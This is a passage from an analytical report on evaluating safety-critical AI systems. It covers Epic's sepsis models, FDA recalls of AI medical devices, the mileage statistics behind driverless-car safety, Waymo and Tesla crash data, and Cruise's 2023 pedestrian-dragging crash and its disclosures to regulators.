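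The best evidence for Epic's sepsis model would be fewer deaths. Healthcare Innovation reported that the company pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the model improves outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in one hospital system were 44% lower after the alarms began than before. But the researchers identified patients from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no lives are saved.

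Other hospitals got mixed results, with published AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught too few cases to be useful in two county emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where patients were sicker.

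### The revised model

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and organ failure rather than on bills. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the original model. The definition dates from 2016, and Epic released that model in 2018.

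The new version uses a more flexible kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and Epic can retrain it on each hospital's past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 encounters that followed its introduction. Andrew Wong and Singh had worked on the 2021 study.

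The newer model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The original model, which kept running unseen in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Comparing the new figures with the 0.63 from 2021 instead would exaggerate the gain, because the later study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited the emergency department and went home. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the outside researchers' results.

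Most of the alarms were still false. When Wong and his co-authors set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours.

Sites also needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. The model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

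The alarm may also influence the outcome it is meant to predict. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts a patient as infected only if staff order cultures and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompts a doctor to order both may be recorded as a case of sepsis. The researchers checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model came into use. A silent test, in which the model runs but nobody sees its scores, avoids the problem.

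Dutta and colleagues trained the model on patients from Mass General Brigham, then ran a silent test at the system's nine hospitals in and around Boston. Over about six months and 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 by the definition US regulators use to judge hospitals' care, and 0.85 by the definition public health officials use to track sepsis. Hospitals tend to hear about only one figure, although the AUC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition.

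The AUC also depended on which patients were included. More than two thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of those patients had sepsis and most got low scores, so they were easy to rank correctly. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. On a ward that gets its patients from the emergency department, the AUC is likely to be closer to 0.75.

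Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, questioned the usual way of calculating the AUC. They ran the new model silently on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system, also in the Boston area, without retraining it on local patients. Like most studies, they used one score per patient. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alarms for every true one.

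Staff, however, see a stream of scores and have to decide each time whether the patient is about to get worse. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. They say counting by patient makes the model look better because it ignores false alarms that sounded well before the sepsis began, and because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, which gives the alarm little time to go off by mistake.

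Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it sounds, to spare the staff. In the Tufts data, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUC to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later ones that would have been right. The Tufts figures are lower than the comparable ones for the retrained versions. Wong and his co-authors found between 0.75 and 0.86 when they judged each score separately over 4 or 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over 8 hours. Retraining may explain part of the gap, though the teams also calculated their figures differently.

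The Tufts results also differed by age. With the threshold Epic suggested for a first trial, the alarm caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but also went off for about a third of the patients in that group who never developed sepsis. In patients under 34 it caught 35%. That group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 22% to 48%. Sensitivity can be measured only in patients who fell ill, so even a test on almost 32,000 hospitalizations gives an imprecise estimate for a group in which the illness is rare.

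In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals using the new model, and more than 100 organisations still using the original. Nobody has yet shown that the new model saves lives, and Wong and his co-authors advise hospitals to test it on their own patients.

### How AI devices reach the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI products that count as medical devices, such as software that looks for strokes in brain scans. In May 2026, it cleared Bayesian Health's device for flagging sepsis, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown from fewer than 700 in 2023 to 1,247 by late August 2025.

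Nearly all of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers do not have to test the device prospectively, on new patients as they receive care, and many devices therefore go on sale with little or no clinical evidence.

The FDA had not changed this position by August 2025, the date of the latest source used here. In 2023 it published three draft guidances on the 510(k) route, including advice on when a maker might need clinical data. MedTech Dive reported that none was final two years later.

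### Recalls of devices without clinical validation

Researchers have used recalls to study whether untested devices have more problems later. A recall is the correction or withdrawal of a faulty device, and the FDA keeps a public database of recalls.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

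The researchers read the FDA's summary of each device to see whether its maker had reported any clinical validation, either on past patient data or in a prospective trial. After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020, they estimated that the odds of recall (devices recalled divided by devices not recalled) were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. The 95% interval was 1.6 to 4.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

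Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached a less definite result in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. The dataset came from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier survey of the same devices.

Ren and colleagues estimated that devices whose public documents did not show whether a clinical study existed were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices that had a study. This figure is a hazard ratio, which compares the recall rates of two groups among devices not yet recalled. Its 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference. The researchers still describe the first group as more likely to be recalled, because they had decided to count an 80%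 probability of a higher risk as evidence.

The raw numbers behind the two results are closer than the headline figures suggest:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not clear from the documents | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices with no study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, similar to the odds ratio of 2.8. The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. The largest was whether the software was sold on its own, with a recall rate of 2.1%, or built into equipment such as a scanner, with a rate of 12.1%. Equipment has more parts that can go wrong, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this.

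The statistical method also lowered the estimate. Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalls and a long list of possible causes, so they used a Bayesian model that assumes most causes have little effect unless there is strong evidence of a larger one. This protects against false discoveries but can hide a real but moderate effect.

They also adjusted for problems, such as wrong outputs, that users and manufacturers had reported once a device was on sale. That may have removed part of the effect they were looking for. If poor testing leads to wrong outputs, and wrong outputs lead to recalls, comparing only devices with the same record of wrong outputs will make testing look less important than it is.

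Their method is clearly better at handling recently authorised devices. They measured the time from authorisation to recall, so a device cleared in 2024 did not count as safe merely because it had not been recalled yet. Lee and colleagues allowed for this only roughly, by separating newer devices from older ones.

Lee and colleagues' result is therefore statistically stronger, but it leaves more room for other explanations. The two studies are not independent, since both started from the FDA's public list and many of the same devices and recalls must appear in each. The most useful predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, was the number of patients in clinical trials, but this is not independent support because its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data.

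### What recalls leave out

Neither study measured how much each device was used. A device that reads a million scans a year will probably have more recalls than one that reads a thousand, even if it fails less often. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and that their devices had 5.9 times the odds of recall. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger sales would also explain the difference, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

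Recalls also cover faults that have nothing to do with the AI. Twenty-seven of the 182 recalls in Lee and colleagues' study concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which a clinical test of the software's accuracy would probably not have prevented. Ren and colleagues found that the most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them, ahead of faults in the software or its output.

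Other failures never lead to a recall because nobody detects them. A broken scanner is obvious to its operator, but an alarm that stays silent for a patient who later develops sepsis looks, at the time, like an alarm that is working. The Michigan researchers found the Epic model's missed cases only by reviewing 38,455 hospital stays. The absence of recalls therefore doesn't show that a device is accurate, because its users may not have checked.

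The link between missing validation and recalls also does not show that one causes the other. A company that skips clinical testing may also be careless about manufacturing or customer support, which a clinical study would not fix. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because a careful company may both test its device and report faults promptly, and so have more recalls than a careless one. Settling the question would require comparing errors per patient among similar devices with and without prior testing.

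Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that companies don't run clinical tests because nobody requires them to. He and his colleagues recommend requiring tests on people before clearance, or rewarding companies that keep collecting results afterwards. Dai also suggested that the FDA could withdraw a clearance after five years if the maker had published no clinical data and no evidence that the device works in practice. This rule would still let a company sell an untested device for five years.

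## How many miles it takes to show that a driverless car is safe

A hospital can check a sepsis alarm against thousands of past patients who had sepsis. Driverless cars are harder to check because fatal crashes, the failure people fear most, are rare. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. That is 1.10 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, or about one per 91 million miles.

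### The 275-million-mile calculation

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Researchers who compared this record with human driving had too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles would be enough.

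They started with a car that never kills anyone. The US death rate they used, from 2013, was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. By the rule of three, matching human drivers with 95% confidence takes

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

NHTSA's rate for 2025 gives 272 million miles. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit that makes its own estimates, put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, and that rate gives 267 million. The number of miles needed has hardly changed since 2016, but it would rise if people drove more safely. At the 1994 rate of 1.73, it would have been 173 million.

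### Why showing an improvement takes billions of miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death shows only that a driverless car is no worse than human drivers. Suppose the car is 20% better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would average 3 deaths and the car 2.4, a difference too small to tell the two rates apart.

The difference can be detected only when the counts are large. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the better car about 43. Chance typically moves a count up or down by about its square root, which for 43 is between 6 and 7, and the 95% upper bound on 43 deaths is about 54. So at 5 billion miles the better car just passes the test if it has the expected number of deaths, but half the time it would have more and fail. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it needs 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing.

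The smaller the improvement, the more miles it takes to prove. A car that is 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would usually pass after about 580 million miles.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure:

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
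|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before selling them and would need other methods, such as simulation.

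### Objections to counting miles

The RAND report's estimates in years assume a fleet of 100 cars. Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, called one of them, 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), on a mailing list for safety engineers, Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, replied that the RAND report is about whether to allow a car into mass use, when no large fleet exists yet. Aviation regulators can see afterwards that most airliners had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, it is hard for them to know that it will not be one of the rare bad ones.

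Other critics object to the use of a single total. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that rates of deaths, injuries and minor crashes are correlated. A car much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, so a few million miles already provide some evidence about deaths. It is reasonable to expect improvement in both, but the size of the improvement may differ, because a driverless car can be far better than people at avoiding some kinds of crash and only somewhat better at avoiding others.

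A mileage target also counts easy miles the same as hard ones. The same critique notes that interstate highways carried about a quarter of the miles driven in the US in 2015 but had only about 12% of fatal crashes, less than half the rate per mile of other roads. A company could collect 275 million miles much faster on interstates and learn little about how safely its cars drive on city streets. Driverless Future suggests measuring hours driven or intersections crossed instead.

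The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing its software. After a crash, a developer can correct the fault in every car at once, so the old record may make the current software look worse than it is. An update can also introduce a new fault, and then the old record makes the software look better than it is. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accounted for updates by fitting models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, which are occasions when a car left autonomous mode.

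### How much mileage adds to earlier confidence

Strigini accepts the RAND arithmetic but thinks the question is unrealistic, since nobody would build a car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety before it reaches public roads. He and his colleagues calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence, using Bayesian inference, a way of updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

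Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is extremely safe, with a death rate about a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and allow a 10% chance that it is no better than a human driver. The odds that it is extremely safe are then 9 to 1. The car drives 69 million miles without a death. An extremely safe car would almost certainly do that, while a car no better than a human driver would have about a 47% chance. The clean record therefore roughly halves the weight of the worse possibility, so the odds become 9 to 0.47, or about 19 to 1, and confidence rises from 90% to 95%.

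*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, gives this figure of 69 million miles, against RAND's 275 million. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only how confident they are in a particular failure rate, because they can rarely describe their beliefs in full. The method then assumes the remaining beliefs are those least favourable to the car, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains. That is why the bad car in the example is only as dangerous as a human driver. A clean record would have ruled out a much worse car more quickly, because such a car would have been involved in a death sooner.

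The reduction in miles comes entirely from the engineers' starting confidence. If they start at 50%, the same calculation requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. The reduction also disappears if people die. With 43 deaths, the number expected in the 5-billion-mile example, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the standard methods. A car as safe as the engineers believed would almost never have 43 deaths, so the deaths contradict their starting belief, and it takes tens of billions of miles to overcome that.

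The Bayesian argument therefore reduces the miles needed only if a company can justify its prior confidence that the car is safe. That confidence has to come from design reviews, simulations and track tests, which outsiders can seldom inspect. Strigini has made a similar point about aircraft since 1993, when he and Bev Littlewood showed that flying a new airliner before certification adds almost no support for a claim of one accident in a billion hours.

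### Waymo after 271 million miles

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. About 100 million of those miles came in the first half of 2026, judging by the earlier total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

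The total is almost exactly the 272 million miles that the calculation now requires, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in the Phoenix area, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, and a single death raises the distance needed to about 430 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor match for the city streets where Waymo drives. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

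It has enough for less severe outcomes:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries is much more precise because it is based on more than 180 crashes, but the reduction varied widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it.

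### The choice of human benchmark

These reductions depend on which human drivers Waymo compares itself with. It uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The human injury rate in this benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

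The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and old cars. Driverless Future doubts that society would accept a machine that only matched it. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing fleet mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

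The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study covering 25.3 million miles, which tested whether the age of people's cars explains the gap in injury claims. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Car age therefore explains little of the gap, but the study did not compare Waymo with sober, careful drivers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries.

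Waymo's researchers have published two of these comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises them. Across 7.1 million miles, crashes with a reported injury were 80% below the human rate and police-reported crashes were 55% below it. At 56.7 million miles, there were enough crashes to analyse eleven types separately, and Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The results at 271 million miles use the same methods but have not been published in a journal.

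The best check from outside Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Driverless operators must report even trivial contact to the government, but people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 incidents involving several companies and kept those that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, they kept only 22%.

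That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco, a 90% reduction, is for injury crashes and covers a longer period, so it doesn't contradict the 35% figure. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies had not disclosed their mileage.

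All of this evidence comes from surface streets. Waymo left its limited freeway mileage out of its comparisons, and in May 2026 it paused freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. It also pools the miles from every software version since driverless service began, because it says splitting them would leave too few for each version.

### Tesla's claim of nine times fewer collisions

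Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, needs a human driver to watch the road and be ready to take over while it steers, brakes and accelerates. In the twelve months covered by Tesla's October 2026 figures, cars in North America drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD on and had 1,579 major collisions, meaning those that set off an airbag or another restraint. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that this is one per 6 million miles, which Tesla describes as nine times fewer than its estimate of one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

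With that many collisions, chance could shift the FSD rate by only about 5%. The comparison with Tesla's US average is weaker, because Teslas that people drove by hand, with emergency braking and other aids switched on, had one major collision per 2 million miles. That is already three times better than the average, so FSD can account for only the remaining factor of three. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the US average represents cars more than 12 years old. His *New Tesla FSD safety data* called the November 2025 edition of the report "marketing puffery". Tesla concedes that its data and the government's use different methods, which may make the average too high or too low, but calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

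Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and they may use it more often where driving is easy. *Article 39*, a set of Tesla studies supporting its requests for exemptions from vehicle rules, partly addresses this by comparing cars using FSD with hand-driven Teslas that had the safety aids on, separately for each type of road. The cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions. This is the most useful comparison Tesla has published, though drivers may still prefer FSD in good weather or light traffic. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that roads other than highways made up 42% of FSD miles by October 2026, up from 36% in November 2025. Such a shift would worsen the average collision rate across all roads even if the software stayed the same.

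None of this shows how the cars would do without a supervisor. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are closer to Waymo's service, but they had a safety monitor on board for most of their miles up to February 2026. They had 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* compares that with Tesla's estimate of one minor collision per 229,000 miles of human driving.

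That comparison is unfair to Tesla because the 14 crashes include very minor contact, such as a bump into an SUV at about 2 miles per hour, though that one still led to a hospital visit. If the share that IIHS found applied here, only about three of the 14 would have been reported to the police, or one per 270,000 miles, compared with Jalopnik's figure of about one per 500,000 for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to show whether the robotaxis are worse than human drivers.

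### Scatter in the disengagement records

Even a rate with a good mileage figure behind it can mislead if the events are more irregular than the statistics assume. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with the California records in which Zoox had fewer disengagements than Waymo but a higher rate. In full, the records cover 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019:

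| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Scatter (1 = as assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

Pony AI has the fewest disengagements but only the third-lowest rate.

The fourth column gives a model's estimate of how much each company's rate changed per month. Waymo's fell by 2.1% a month, which would add up to a drop of almost 40% over the two years. Whether that is a real improvement depends on how much the monthly figures vary by chance.

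Statisticians usually assume that counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which events happen independently at a given rate and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. A month with 9 expected disengagements would typically have between 6 and 12. Real counts often vary more than this, which is called overdispersion. For example, a spell of bad weather or a new route can cause several disengagements close together. The last column of the table measures this variation, and Waymo's figure of 2.03 means that the variance of its counts was about twice that of a Poisson distribution.

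Under the Poisson assumption, the 95% range for Waymo's trend runs from a fall of 4.2% a month to a rise of 0.1%, which looks like a probable improvement. Doubling the variance widens the range by a factor of the square root of two, so that it runs from a fall of 5.1% to a rise of 1.0%, which is too wide to distinguish an improvement from no change. Pan and his co-authors recommend continued monitoring rather than reporting progress. Pony AI's data were more scattered than Waymo's, but its improvement was large enough to remain clear after the correction, as was Cruise's.

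Waymo's safety page also uses the Poisson assumption for its confidence ranges. More scatter than that assumption allows would hardly matter for an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but it would matter for a comparison based on a handful of events, such as serious injuries in one city.

The correction widens the ranges but does not explain the scatter, and the analysis combines all of a company's cars, which may have differed. Cruise had a low rate and the clearest improvement, but its disengagement record could not show how a car would behave with nobody on board to take over, which was the situation when a Cruise car struck a pedestrian in October 2023.

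## The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise was a San Francisco robotaxi company, about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023 one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Five days earlier, Cruise had announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers.

### The safety record Cruise published

Cruise (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Compared with human drivers there, its cars had 54% fewer collisions, 92% fewer in which they were the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

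The comparison came from a study by the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, which recorded 5.6 million miles of driving by ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the drivers' rate as 64.9 crashes per million miles. This was a fairer standard than the national average of one reported crash per 515,000 miles, which includes driving on quiet rural roads and leaves out many minor crashes.

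Cruise's first figures used a rougher estimate of the human crash rate, about 50 crashes per million miles. After the study's final rate appeared, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) raised the three reductions to 65%, 94% and 74%. The cars' record still covered the same million miles, and only the human benchmark had changed.

The percentages were based on few collisions. Cruise listed 36, but it excluded those too slight for the human study to have detected, and a 65% reduction implies that it counted only about 23. By the same arithmetic, the 94% was based on two collisions and the 74% on three. With three collisions, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 95%. The 94% also depended on Cruise's own judgement of who had caused each collision and on an assumption that human drivers cause half of theirs.

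Five of the 36 collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles. In all five, the Cruise car was standing still when the person came into contact with it, so the record contained no case of a moving Cruise car hitting a person.

### The crash, second by second

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. In Exponent's timeline, zero is the moment when the robotaxi hit the woman:

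| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the next one, where a Nissan is approaching | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
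| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops again, 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Nobody was in the robotaxi.

The robotaxi's software had tracked the woman correctly for half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It predicted that she would be out of the car's lane in time, so the car kept accelerating towards her while she was in the crosswalk. California law requires drivers in that situation to slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect the pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car may have broken this rule, and that accelerating left it less time to react to a surprise.

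About two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for the two were already consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own. The robotaxi moved slightly to the right within its lane and kept accelerating. Exponent thought that some drivers would have braked when the Nissan hit her, while others might not have noticed. By its estimates, a driver reacting to that impact would have needed 3.1 to 4.2 seconds to respond and stop, but would have had only 2.9.

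After the Nissan hit the woman, the software identified her only intermittently, but it detected that something was in the road ahead and treated it as a possible person, as designed. It ordered braking about half a second after she landed, which slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before the impact. A human driver would probably have reacted even later. But Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if the software had ordered braking when she landed, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

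Up to this point, an ordinary driver might have done no better. The clearest failure came after the impact. The car's lidar, which measures distances with lasers, had a poor view of the area close to the bumper and could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The collision software used this incomplete tracking to place her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

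After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it moved off again after standing still for about a twentieth of a second. Exponent is much firmer here about human drivers, concluding that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

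A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person. Her body held the car back until a wheel spun, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds eventually triggered a stop. Without that mismatch, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The car's remote operators in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

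The woman survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

### What Cruise told reporters and regulators

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They had staff show reporters a video that ended around the moment of impact. Staff also kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian, although the communications team knew by then that it had moved again.

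Cruise planned to show government officials the full 45-second video and wait for questions. Its staff did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and none of these officials asked about the dragging. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly and asked about it.

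Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. But the two written reports it filed in the first ten days left out the dragging. A paralegal had prepared them with little supervision. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

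Two other regulators penalised the company. Chapman (2024), in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported that NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. California's utilities commission, which regulates paid passenger services, fined it $112,500.

### The recall and the end of the service

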